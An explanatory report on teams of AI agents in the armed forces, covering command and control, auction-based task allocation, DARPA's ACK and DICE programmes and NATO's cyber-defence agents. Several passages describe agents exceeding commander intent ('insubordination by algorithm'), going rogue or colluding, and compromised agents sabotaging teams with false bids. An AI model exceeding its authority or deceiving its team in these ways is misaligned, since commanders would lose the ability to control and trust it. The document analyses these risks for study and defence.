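# Teams of AI Agents in the Armed Forces: How They Are Designed, Commanded and Governed

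## What military agent teams are and who commands them

A military multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that share a military task and affect one another's choices. An agent is software, or a machine run by software, that pursues an assigned goal by choosing its own steps and acting on its surroundings. Armed forces are developing these systems to defend computer networks, help staffs plan, find targets and fly armed drones together. People direct them through command and control (C2). C2 is the authority to direct forces and the means of doing so, including people, procedures and communications.

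Two US programmes from 2026 give an idea of the range. In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of software agents that scan intelligence and give commanders options. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single four-star headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts. The officials building it want it to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its approved mission centres on building and sustaining cheap unmanned systems with industry. Who directs a group of agents during an operation, and what that person must approve, is a separate question.

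### Basic terms

People use the word "agent" loosely. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) counts a program that runs a scheduled search for its user as an agent. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency when it pursues a goal without step-by-step instructions, acts without a human intermediary and adapts to surprises. One of their examples is software that updates a naval task group's shared map of the situation and chooses on its own which ship's or aircraft's sensors to query next.

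A course of action is a worked-out plan for a mission, offered to a commander as one of several options. For example, one option might be to cross a river by the northern bridge at night, and another to fly troops over it. Richard and colleagues describe a multi-agent system that drafts such options. One agent models supplies, another models strike options, and a third models the reconnaissance the plan would need.

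That planning aid is a decision-support system, which gives people information, assessments or options but does not itself apply force. A simpler one might flag vehicles in hours of drone video. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such a weapon does not need modern AI. The Israeli Harpy drone, which arguably qualifies, has been able to detect and attack enemy radars since the early 1990s.

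The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. For example, a drone spots a rocket launcher, an analyst confirms it, a commander approves the strike, artillery fires, and a second drone checks the damage. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) place autonomous weapons only in the attack stage of this process. Decision-support systems can be used in nearly all of the process, from drawing up target lists to assessing the damage.

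### How authority passes down

A commander has legal authority over a force, chooses its objective and course of action, decides how much risk to accept and answers for the result. The staff supports these decisions by gathering intelligence, estimating fuel and ammunition, drafting options, turning the chosen one into orders and tracking what happens. Rules of engagement are orders that specify against whom, where, with which weapons and with whose permission a unit may use force. A patrol might be free to return fire at once but need a general's consent before calling an air strike near a village.

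Command and control are different activities. Richard and colleagues describe command as setting the intent and the starting conditions, and control as changing those conditions as events unfold. In Marine Corps doctrine, control includes feedback about the effects of an action. An article in the military strategy magazine War on the Rocks draws on this doctrine to suggest that most of the US military would do better to think of "command and feedback".

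No commander can make every decision in combat. US Army doctrine, in The Lightning Press' *ADRP 6-0 Mission Command (2012)*, explains that nobody knows enough or can keep up with the number of decisions, and that subordinates on the spot often understand the situation better. Commanders therefore issue a commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose and the result they want, and leave much of the method to their subordinates. A captain ordered to hold a bridge so that a division can cross by dawn may look for a ford if the bridge is lost, because the purpose is to get the division across. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff call this approach mission command and link it to mutual trust and a thorough grasp of the intent at every level. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* adds that people who have lost contact with higher headquarters should be able to carry on from the intent alone.

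A goal given to an agent looks much like an order of this kind, because it sets the aim and leaves the steps open. But the captain has trained with the commander, can ask what the order was for, and can be punished for abusing the freedom it gave. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, worry that systems may exceed the commander's intent by doing things nobody programmed or anticipated, which they call "insubordination by algorithm".

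A command and control (C2) unit is the headquarters, cell or operator team that directs and oversees a group of agents. Richard and colleagues borrow a scheme from the C2 theorists Alberts and Hayes, who describe any C2 arrangement by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. Agents can change all three, and so shift authority, without anyone in the organisation deciding to. Software that chooses which sources to consult shapes what the commander can reason about, even if the commander makes every formal decision afterwards.

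### Central orchestration, peer-to-peer coordination and the hybrid

Designers organise agents in two basic ways. In central orchestration, a single agent or program, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts and assembles the results. The planning aid with its supply, strike and reconnaissance agents works this way. In peer-to-peer coordination, the agents divide the work by exchanging messages, without a central planner. They may negotiate, trading offers, bids or conclusions until they agree on one plan. For example, four drones searching a valley could auction its sectors among themselves.

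Control of a swarm can be centralised to different degrees. Another War on the Rocks article places hierarchical control next to full central control. In a hierarchy, "squad" agents direct the individual drones, and higher-level controllers direct the squads. The most decentralised form the article describes is emergent coordination, in which each drone simply reacts to the others, as animals in a swarm do.

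An orchestrator that receives every report can compute an efficient plan for the whole group, and inspectors have one obvious place to look when something goes wrong. But the group then depends on that orchestrator. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) describes central systems as brittle when communications fail or become saturated, and peer-to-peer swarms as robust but less efficient and harder to verify formally. The same trade-off appears among purely digital agents. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), decentralised groups rely less on a single controller, but their overall organisation comes to depend on a sequence of local decisions and on what each agent has retained.

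Zhou and Hunt propose a hybrid that starts under a central planner and drops into peer-to-peer coordination where conditions demand it. Each region of the group compares two costs:

J_C = E_C + w·S (central control)

J_D = E_D + γΦ (local coordination)

E_C is the ordinary overhead of running that region from the centre. S lists the stresses sensed there, such as jamming, congestion or a broken link, and w weights them. E_D is the efficiency lost by following local rules, and γΦ is the expected effort of reconciling the region with the centre afterwards. When the overhead of central control exceeds that of local coordination by enough, the region switches to local coordination. The threshold for switching back is different, which keeps the region from switching back and forth when the two are close. A few drones behind a hill can therefore negotiate among themselves while the rest still take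 direction from the planner.

Zhou and Hunt list several triggers that matter to an armed force. One is the loss of the human operator through fatigue, distraction or a failed link. Another is suspicion that an enemy has compromised the central node, in which case the agents reject its directives and fall back on consensus among themselves. This is a sensible defence against spoofed commands, but it means software determines whether an order is genuine, and a commander would need to know that before sending the group out.

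### Three degrees of human involvement

How the agents organise themselves does not determine how much a person takes part. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2020), points out that even a swarm ultimately operates at the direction of human decision makers. Teams differ in how late in the process a person can still influence the outcome.

A system with a "human in the loop" waits for a person to authorise each action. With a "human on the loop", a person supervises and can intervene, but the system does not wait for permission. With a human "out of the loop", a person activates the system and has no part in its decisions after that. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to US policy, which classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is.

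One machine can belong to different categories at different times. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. Yet according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target. The hybrid groups that Zhou and Hunt describe could change category in mid-flight if losing the link to the operator also removed the requirement for approval.

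Approvals also vary in how much they cover. Under US policy a person may approve a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, instead of each vehicle. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the original approval covers hunting them down one at a time, and what responsibility the commander who gave it bears.

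Pentagon doctrine is moving towards less human approval and more human monitoring. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine. In it, the Pentagon expects a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

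### Why armed forces want agent teams

Advocates give four main reasons, and all of them are claims about what agents will do once in service.

One reason for using teams of agents is the volume of data. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, starts from the problem that command and control (C2) centres are struggling with the amount and pace of incoming information, and that people still do most of the work of combining it. In principle, a team of agents could read all of it.

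Speed is the reason officials stress most for using agent teams. Commanders will get clearly presented options "within seconds", the Department of War promises in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its announcement of the launch. It gives no measurements to support the figure, and producing options is only part of the time needed to reach a sound decision. The promise draws on an old idea in military theory that the side which observes, decides and acts faster gains the advantage. Annett and Giordano accept that speed helps in an emergency, but they object that part of a human commander's value lies in adjusting the pace, and that fast systems on both sides could provoke each other into cycles of escalation that humans can't understand or control.

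Broken communications are a different reason for autonomy, mainly in drones. A machine that needs constant instructions is useless once the enemy jams the link, but one that can finish its task alone or with its neighbours can still be useful. Of the arguments for autonomy, this one most strongly favours weapons that operate without human involvement after activation, because jamming also cuts off the supervisor.

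The last reason is a shortage of people. Anduril describes teams of drones under "a single human operator", and the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* lists a lighter mental load on soldiers among the hoped-for benefits. But as a swarm grows, people must shift from controlling individual machines to controlling the swarm as a whole, according to a 2015 op-ed from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Oversight also requires people, and a Pentagon intelligence security official told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and acknowledged that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

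### When advice becomes an instruction

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish decision-support systems from autonomous weapons by how their errors lead to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. The distinction is clear on paper, but they show that a change of mode can be enough to cross it. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

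Agent teams add a further difficulty because one agent's output becomes another's input, often as ordinary sentences. In a hypothetical chain of four agents, the first studies satellite images and reports a probable missile launcher. The second combines that report with a radio intercept and raises the confidence. A planning agent then puts the launcher at the top of a target list, and an allocation agent assigns the nearest armed drone. None of the first three agents can fire anything, so a tester who examined each alone would call it decision support. If a person must approve the strike before the drone receives its task, the whole chain is still advice, though the word "probable" may have been dropped two steps earlier. If the drone can attack on the allocation agent's message without that approval, the same image report starts an autonomous attack.

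A human approval step can also weaken while remaining in place. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own deliberation, can turn a person into a passive approver. They suggest examining the conditions of use, the system's connection to weapons and the thresholds for authorisation, instead of relying on fixed categories. Just Security raises a similar concern about the US rules, whose definitions apply to the individual weapon, while autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected platforms.

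### The kinds of evidence

The evidence on agent teams is uneven. Designs on paper, like the Brazilian one, show what a system would contain and where people would come in, but they cannot show that it works. Simulations let researchers repeat an attack thousands of times under known conditions, but the results apply only as far as the simulated world resembles the real one. Experiments with human supervisors measure real attention and mistakes, though no lives are at stake. Field trials add weather, terrain and actual radios, usually under conditions the organisers chose. Wartime reports cover the most realistic conditions but are the least reliable, since they often come from a manufacturer or a warring party, and outsiders can seldom check what the software did. Reviews of testing practice depend on what armed forces publish. Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, centred on the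 US, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 practices, but they caution that classified programmes may already fill some of the gaps they found. Official rules state what a force must do and are only weak evidence of what it does. Ethicists can work out what responsible delegation would require, but they have to rely on the other sources for facts about machines and soldiers.

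## How agents bid for and agree on tasks

A group of agents without a central planner needs a rule for deciding which of them does what. Many designers borrow one from markets. Each agent estimates how well it could do a task and turns the estimate into a bid, and the agent with the best bid gets the task. The idea is more than forty years old and appears in drone fleets, radar networks and the negotiation function of NATO's design for cyber-defence agents.

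### The contract net protocol

Smith (1980) described an early form of this market in *The Contract Net Protocol* while working at a Canadian defence research laboratory. The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, partly funded the work. Smith wanted to spread work over a network of computers, or nodes, none of which had enough information to solve the whole problem.

The paper's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some nodes have computing power but no sensors, and others have sensors but little computing power. A node with a task to hand out becomes its manager and broadcasts an announcement that briefly describes the task and gives the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must include and a deadline. Here the manager needs sensors in a certain area, and each bid must give the bidder's position and equipment.

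Sensor nodes that meet the conditions rank the announcements they have received by how close each manager is, and send a bid to the nearest one, because a short link causes fewer communication problems. The manager chooses bidders that together cover its area with a good mix of sensor types. It sends each of them an award, which makes them contractors.

These roles last only as long as the task. A contractor can split its task, announce the pieces and become the manager for those pieces, so a hierarchy forms without anyone setting it in advance. A manager that gets no bids can ask the nodes why. If they are all busy, it can wait, and if none qualifies, it can loosen the conditions. If a contractor fails, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again.

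Smith ran the protocol only in simulation and thought it best suited to problems that divide into fairly independent parts. Many military tasks don't divide that way. If jamming has to start a minute before the aircraft arrive, for example, the jamming and flying agents can't treat their contracts as separate jobs.

### Auctions without an auctioneer

In a contract net, every task still has a manager, and losing the manager puts the task at risk. Brunet's MIT master's thesis, *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment* (2008), removed the manager for teams of vehicles that search for and track targets. Choi, Brunet and How then published the algorithms with proofs in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (2009). Engineers still adapt them. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), for example,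 uses a modified version to divide observations among satellites.

The simpler of the two is the consensus-based auction algorithm, in which each drone takes one task at a time. Every drone keeps its own list of the highest bid it has received for each task and the name of the bidder. It then repeats four steps:

1. Scoring. The drone works out a score for each task from what it has to go on, such as distance, fuel and sensors.
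2. Local bidding. It sets aside any task for which its score doesn't beat the highest bid on its list. From the rest it picks the task with the highest score and enters itself as the winner.
3. Exchange of winning bids. It sends its list to the drones it can reach. For each task, every drone keeps the higher bid, with a fixed rule for ties.
4. Release of lost tasks. If a drone receives a higher bid for the task it holds, it gives the task up and goes back to bidding.

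In symbols, drone i picks the task

J_i = arg max_j (c_ij · h_ij)

where c_ij is its score for task j, and h_ij is 1 if that score beats the highest bid on its list and 0 if it does not. The process ends when the lists stop changing.

Robots can agree on tasks without all being in range of each other. In the version that *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) tests, a robot sends only the entries that have changed and can pass on bids it received from a neighbour. Two robots on opposite sides of a hill can therefore settle a conflict over a task through a third one above it.

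### A worked example

Suppose two drones can each take one of two tasks. Task 1 is to watch a crossroads and task 2 is to watch a ferry landing. Their scores are:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 9 | 8 |
| Drone B | 8 | 2 |

At first neither list contains any bids, so both drones pick task 1. A bids 9 and B bids 8. When they exchange lists, B sees A's higher bid, releases task 1 and bids 2 for task 2, the only one left. Nothing changes after that, so A watches the crossroads, B watches the ferry landing, and the total is 9 + 2 = 11.

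The best assignment puts A on task 2 and B on task 1, for a total of 16. A would lose one point by switching and B would gain six. But the drones keep their current tasks, because no one has outbid A for task 1 and the algorithm has no step in which drones look for swaps that would raise the total. A dispatcher with all four numbers would find the better assignment at once.

This is a drawback of deciding locally. The algorithm is what computer scientists call greedy, meaning that it always takes the highest remaining score, so it can assign a drone to one task when that drone was the only one good at another.

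### From single tasks to bundles

Drones usually have more than one thing to do. In the consensus-based bundle algorithm, each drone builds an ordered list of tasks, its bundle, and bids on each task by how much it would add to what the drone already plans to do. Buckman, How and Choi, in *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation*, write the bid as

c_ij = max_n [ S_i(path with j inserted at position n) − S_i(path) ]

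S_i is the value of drone i's whole route, and the drone tries the new task at every position n on that route. It keeps adding the task with the largest gain, as long as its bid beats the highest one it knows of and it still has room. It then exchanges lists with its neighbours as before, along with timestamps that show how recent its information about each of the other drones is.

Here, a drone that loses a task must also release every task it added to its bundle afterwards. If each drone in the example can take two tasks and A plans to watch the crossroads first, it will reach the ferry landing late, so the ferry landing adds only 5 points instead of 8. A therefore bids 9 for the crossroads and 5 for the ferry landing. Another drone then outbids A for the crossroads. A's bid for the ferry landing is now out of date, because it assumed a detour that A will no longer make. A releases both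 tasks and bids again, offering 8 for the ferry landing.

*Tracking mulitple targets with multiple radars using Distributed Auctions* (2023) adapts the bundle algorithm to radars, which don't need a route, so the order of their targets doesn't matter. The adapted algorithm runs the auction twice, once to find each target's main radar and once to find an optional second one.

### When the bidding ends, and how good the result is

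Choi and colleagues proved that both algorithms reach an assignment without conflicts, meaning that no two drones end up with the same task. The proof for the bundle algorithm depends on a condition called diminishing marginal gains. Adding tasks to a bundle must never make another task more valuable:

c_ij(b) ≥ c_ij(b + b′)

Here b is a bundle and b′ is anything added to the end of it. The ferry landing meets the condition, because its value falls from 8 to 5 once A has taken the crossroads. Some military tasks don't meet it, such as locating an enemy radio. One bearing gives only a direction, but adding a second from a different place gives a position, so the second can be worth more than the first. A drone's later bids can then rise above its earlier ones, and the proof no longer applies.

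The proof also assumes that the tasks stay the same during the auction and that messages can get from any drone to any other, directly or through others. If those conditions hold, as Buckman and colleagues restate the result, the number of communication rounds grows at most in proportion to

n_t · D

where n_t is the number of tasks and D is the network's diameter, the number of hops between the two drones that are furthest apart. Ten drones strung out along a valley, each in contact only with the next, have a diameter of 9. With 20 tasks, that makes a figure of 180. If all ten could reach each other directly, it would be 20.

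Under the same kind of condition, the drones reach the same result as a central computer that assigns tasks greedily, and their total score is at least half of the best possible one. The one-task case shows why. Each greedy choice uses up one drone and one task, so it can block at most two pairings from the best assignment, and neither can score higher than the pairing chosen. In the example, giving A the crossroads for 9 points blocks two pairings worth 8 each, and their total of 16 is less than twice 9.

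The example's 11 out of 16 is about 69 per cent, well above the limit. The result would be closer to the limit if both 8s were 8.9 and B's score for task 2 were 0, because the auction would then collect 9 of a possible 17.8 points, or about 51 per cent. Results this bad require an unlucky combination of scores. In Brunet's simulations, the bundle algorithm produced better assignments than a rival auction method and reached agreement much faster. In a simulator that Aurora Flight Sciences developed with MIT, it also responded faster and tracked targets better than the method then in use.

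New tasks are harder, because the original algorithm assumes a complete list at the start. Suppose a missile launcher appears after a team has shared out 100 tasks over a network of diameter 5. Rerunning the whole auction could take on the order of 500 rounds. Keeping all existing assignments and auctioning only the launcher takes about 5, but then only drones with spare capacity can bid. Buckman and colleagues propose a compromise in which drones release only the tasks they bid lowest on. If the team has already agreed on its assignments and releases 10 tasks in total, this takes around 50 rounds. A commander who wants a quick response to a new threat therefore has to accept a less thorough reassignment, and somebody has to set that balance before the mission.

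### A cut link and a false bid

If the link between A and B is cut before they exchange any bids, each drone's list contains only its own bid, so both take task 1 and neither watches the ferry landing. If a second drone at the crossroads adds nothing, the team scores 9 points instead of 11. Neither drone has any sign of the conflict, and the convergence proof doesn't apply because it requires a communication path between them.

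When the link comes back, the drones compare bids and B moves to the ferry landing. In a surveillance task, the team only loses some time. If task 1 were a strike on a vehicle, both drones might have fired by then. A designer could make each drone wait for confirmation before it acts, but a jammer could then stop the whole team by blocking the confirmations. Whether to risk acting twice or not acting at all depends on the task, and the auction provides no way to decide.

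Choi and colleagues found their algorithms robust to changes in the network's layout and to differences in the vehicles' information about the situation. Neither property protects the team against false bids. If the link is restored and the team adds drone C, which an enemy has taken over, C can bid 100 for task 1 and then do nothing. A receives the bid, releases task 1 and bids 8 for task 2. B can't beat either bid, so it stays idle. The lists show that the team has earned 108 points, but it has earned only 8. A and B would have earned 11 without C.

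This is a Byzantine failure, in which a group member sends false or inconsistent messages instead of falling silent. The auction has ended properly, with no task assigned twice, but C has left the team worse off than if it had crashed. After a crash, the other drones could have seen that C's task was abandoned and rebid for it.

Computer scientists have protocols for reaching agreement despite Byzantine members. Without signed messages, these protocols work only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty. Such a protocol could stop C from sending A and B different bids, but it wouldn't help here, because A and B already agree on what C bid and the bid itself is false.

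A team needs a check on the bids themselves. It could reject any score higher than a drone of that type could achieve. This would catch the bid of 100 but not a bid of 9.1, which does the same damage. The team could ask for proof of progress and auction the task again if none arrives by a deadline. It could also keep a record of which drones' results match their bids, but the record takes time to build up, and an enemy can have a drone behave well until an important task comes up.

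### What the proof leaves open

A convergence proof shows that, if its conditions hold, bidding will stop after a limited number of rounds with no task assigned twice. The worst-case guarantee is that the total score will be at least half the best possible. Both results take the scores as given. A team that scored an ambulance as highly as a missile launcher would converge just as quickly, and the guarantee would still hold. Neither result shows whether the scores reflect lawful or wise priorities, which depends on the people who write the scoring rules and the information the drones feed into them.

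A designer cannot settle the question by subtracting expected civilian harm from the score either, because a valuable enough target outweighs any amount of harm. A flat prohibition needs a different mechanism, such as removing the target from the list before bidding starts. Smith noted a related problem in a footnote to the 1980 paper. Using a numerical priority means assuming that all nodes agree on what makes a task important, and that importance can be measured on a single scale.

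Auctions are also biased towards the drone that values a task most, even when it does so by mistake. Brunet's drones agree on bids without first agreeing on what is on the ground, which saves messages and lets them work with different pictures of the situation. But suppose three drones correctly classify a vehicle as a tractor and a fourth classifies it as a rocket launcher. The three score the task at zero and the fourth bids high, so the fourth wins because of its error. If the task is to take a closer look, the drone will soon discover the mistake, but if the task is to attack, the team will have disregarded three good reasons to hold fire.

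### A marketplace for the services: Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs

The drones in these examples belong to one team and use one scoring rule, but air forces, navies and armies have different missions and chains of command. *DARPA's ACK* describes Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs, an attempt to build a market among them. The program aims to give mission commanders a decision aid for finding sensors, weapons and support in any service, from submarines to satellites. A fixed kill chain ties a particular sensor to a particular weapon. In a "kill web", the commander can combine whatever is available and replace a part that is lost.

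DARPA treats a commander who needs something done as a consumer, and units that could do it as suppliers. Software it calls "virtual liaisons" sits between them and gives users a simplified way into a much larger marketplace of capabilities. A supplier offers an effect without revealing how it would produce it. For example, a unit with a secret sensor could offer to track a ship without disclosing that the sensor exists.

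The defence news site C4ISRNET reported in June 2020 that the system borrowed tools from e-commerce and online auctions. Tim Grayson, who then ran the DARPA office responsible for it, said that an available asset "raises its hand". By design, a separate airspace-planning programme would work out how an aircraft would get to the target. DARPA had given BAE Systems a software contract of about $3.1 million in December 2019.

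Hiding the method protects secrets but limits what a buyer can judge. A commander who weighs the danger to people near a target needs to know whether the effect will come from a large bomb or a jammer. An offer could estimate that danger without naming the weapon, but the commander would then rely on a supplier's estimate that is hard to check.

DARPA itself says it is also difficult to compare the value of a new mission with what the supporting unit gives up. If a destroyer uses an interceptor to protect an army base, it has one fewer for its own defence. The navy and the army may value that interceptor very differently, and no algorithm can determine which valuation is right, so a senior commander might have to decide.

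The software took part in a US Air Force exercise from August 31 to September 4, 2020, with live aircraft, ships and air-defence batteries. In DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020), the programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, describes how it helped an air commander respond to incoming cruise missiles. The software analysed thousands of options and recommended which assets to combine and how to command them. Once the commander had chosen, it sent the plan to other systems, which used automated messages to scramble fighters and intercept the missiles.

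The commander chose before any weapon moved, so the software was a decision-support system in that exercise. The demonstration shows that the components could work together in a scenario the organisers had prepared. DARPA did not publish a comparison with what a human staff would have recommended, or figures for how often the software's recommendations were good. The large number of options was also not much help to the commander, who could have examined only a handful in the time available.

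### DICE: auctions among thousands of AI agents

DARPA's newest programme applies the idea to agents built on large language models and related systems. DARPA published the call for proposals, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), in June. The agents may come from different companies and use different models. Software attached to each agent, called an adaptor, handles its interactions with the others.

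The call begins by arguing against central orchestration, which most teams of language-model agents use today. Besides the group's dependence on one node and the links to it, DARPA points to a bottleneck, because a language model can take in only so much text at once and reports from hundreds of agents eventually exceed that limit. When the situation changes, agents have to report to the centre and wait for a new plan. If an enemy compromises the orchestrator, its errors spread to every agent it directs.

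The arguments about broken links and compromise matter most to an armed force, since an enemy will try to cause both. The bottleneck argument is weaker because a hierarchy of orchestrators could share the reading, and models keep getting better at handling long texts. DARPA expects central orchestration to work better for some missions with well-defined workflows, and it allows bidders to propose temporary leaders that the agents elect themselves. A compromised agent is still dangerous without an orchestrator, as drone C's bid of 100 shows.

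*Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, the programme manager's slides for prospective bidders, gives some evidence that the approach could work (Jha, 2026). In one experiment, a decentralised system called AgentNet outperformed scripted workflows. In another, consensus methods inspired by blockchains held up better against malicious agents. Jha acknowledges on the same slide that decentralised coordination has so far scaled poorly, even on simple missions such as sharing out resources.

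The slides also cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as evidence that a group left to itself drifts from its purpose. Moltbook is a doubtful model for a military team because much of the drift could have come from people. One analysis that Jha cites classed 15.3 per cent of Moltbook's active agents as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as influenced by humans.

#### Forward, bid or volunteer

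DARPA describes an example protocol that contract bidders are free to improve on. A human user gives the mission to whichever agents are within reach, and they spread it through the group. An agent with nothing to contribute can forward the mission unchanged. Otherwise, it can bid for a part it is able to do and broadcast the rest as still open, or volunteer to do everything that remains, which usually happens once others have taken their parts. Bids can carry a cost, and the agents use a consensus method to choose among them.

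Suppose a team of agents must find out which bridges in a valley can carry tanks. A radio relay receives the request, has no relevant skill and forwards it. A camera drone bids to photograph the bridges and broadcasts the remaining task, estimating their strength from the pictures. An engineering agent volunteers for that. No one planned this division of work in advance. If the camera drone crashes, the group auctions the photography again and the engineering agent keeps its task. A new drone can join by bidding.

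This is close to Smith's contract net, in which a failed contractor's task is also put out for bids again. The main difference is that in 1980 a programmer had to define each type of task and the procedures for ranking it, whereas here the agents are supposed to divide the mission themselves. That makes the system more flexible, but the agents may divide the mission badly. If no agent bids to check whether the road to a bridge is mined, the mission can look complete without that step. In DARPA's illustration, a human only issues the mission at the start, so a C2 unit that wanted to inspect the division of work would need an approval gate, where the system must stop until a person authorises the next step.

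DARPA also wants software controls that keep each individual agent to its assigned role over long missions.

#### Targets and tests

The programme is to run for 36 months in three phases. The call gives the targets for size and message growth, and Jha adds the share of agents that may fail or fall under enemy control:

| | Phase 1 (9 months) | Phase 2 (15 months) | Phase 3 (12 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
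| Agents | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Messages in a mission | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Growth in messages needed to plan and recover, for n agents | n² | n log n | n |
| Failed or compromised agents | 20%, benign failures | 20%, Byzantine failures | 33% |

If 100,000 agents each had to exchange a message with every other agent, they would need on the order of 10 billion messages. If the number of messages grew as n log n, where n is the number of agents, they would need about 1.7 million, and if it grew as n, about 100,000. These figures are only orders of magnitude, but only the two lower ones look practical over military radios that an enemy is jamming.

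The failure targets are just as demanding. Classical protocols for Byzantine agreement stop working when roughly a third of the agents are faulty, and DARPA wants more than agreement. Teams must cope with agents that collude, make false commitments or time their failures to do the most harm. They must also build a shared reputation system to identify agents that the others should isolate. DARPA wants the same defence to work whether an enemy has taken over an agent or the agent has "gone rogue" and developed its own goals that conflict with the mission. In the last phase, agents will be able to create other agents, which complicates any system that relies on an agent's past record.

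All of this will happen in simulation, as DARPA's programme page, *DICE*, excludes developing and deploying autonomous systems in the real world. One suggested scenario runs from obtaining raw materials through manufacturing and supply to battle and damage assessment. In it, separate agents might handle a drone's navigation, vision and communications, and together they could turn a surveillance drone into a radio relay. The simulated physics can be coarse because the aim is to test planning and coordination among very large numbers of agents.

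In the programme's tests, teams will compete against a centrally orchestrated system only in the first phase, with missions of about 500 agents. After that, they will compete against each other. A team's success with 100,000 agents would therefore show that decentralised coordination can work at that size, but not that it works better than a well-built hierarchy of orchestrators.

The other limit is that evaluators will simulate failures and compromise by an enemy by instructing some agents to behave as though they had failed, been taken over or gone rogue. In its August answers to bidders' questions, DARPA (2026) described its adversary models as specific but broad, with a focus on manipulating information and behaviour. Instructed misbehaviour is easy to set up and repeat, which suits a comparison between teams, but an actual attacker would study the reputation system and look for the bid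 of 9.1.

The call closed on August 25, 2026, and the official listing that DARPA archived a month later includes neither a budget nor a number of awards. No award announcement had appeared by early December. DARPA told bidders to budget for a start on February 1, 2027, which would put the comparison with central orchestration in about September 2027.

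## NATO's design for cooperating cyber-defence agents

Eight years before DARPA's call for DICE, a NATO research group designed software agents that would defend military computers and negotiate with each other over how to do it. Each Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) would run on the computers of a vehicle, ship or drone, and would find and fight malware mostly without human help. The group produced a reference architecture, a general plan of an agent's parts that different countries could follow so that their agents work together. The architecture is only a design, so it isn't evidence that the agents would beat real malware.

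### Why NATO researchers proposed it

NATO started the group, called IST-152, in September 2016. Its members came from the US Army's research laboratory, the French company Thales and several European universities, among others. Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018) make the case for the agents in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018) describe them in detail in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, a report that the group revised in 2019.

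Both assume that a capable enemy will get malware into NATO's battlefield networks. Kott and colleagues cite a 2018 US government audit, which found that nearly all the major weapons programmes operationally tested between 2012 and 2017 had weaknesses an enemy could use to threaten the mission.

In conventional cyber defence, sensors send data to a central team of analysts, who repair the affected computers remotely. Theron and colleagues would keep this arrangement for office systems and for less critical networks in peacetime. It fails when the enemy jams a vehicle's radio or the vehicle has to keep radio silence to hide. The crew probably won't include a cyber specialist, and a drone has no crew. Some attacks also unfold faster than people can respond. These are good reasons to put a defensive agent on the vehicle, but only the speed of attacks is a reason to let it act alone when the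 radio link is working.

The agent may have to delete or quarantine software, and Kott and colleagues accept that it could break the computer it is defending. They argue that commanders must weigh this risk against the death and destruction an unopposed attack could cause. Which risk is greater depends heavily on how often the agent mistakes harmless software for malware.

### The five functions

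Each agent has five functions: sensing, planning and action selection, collaboration and negotiation, execution, and learning. Sensing gathers data about the computer and about the agent itself, and compares the data with patterns the agent already knows. If it finds a problem, it starts the planning function, which Kott and colleagues divide into two operations:

f_a(state) → possible actions

f_w(state, action) → possible future states

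In one example, a vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed and the agent has picked up an unfamiliar radio transmission. The first operation returns three options: do nothing, shut down one radio or shut down the whole computer system. The second predicts what each option would lead to, for instance that a weapon might malfunction after the radio is shut down. By repeating the two operations, the agent builds a tree of plans. Three actions at every step give 3⁵ = 243 possible five-step sequences, but 100 actions give ten billion, so the agent has to discard most branches without examining them.

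Action selection then compares the predicted results with the agent's goals, such as protecting data, keeping the crew safe and completing the mission. In a parked vehicle, the agent might plant a fake password file to find out who is attacking. In combat, where a mistake could do the most harm, it considers fewer alternatives and takes one of the first plans it finds, such as restoring the changed file from a backup.

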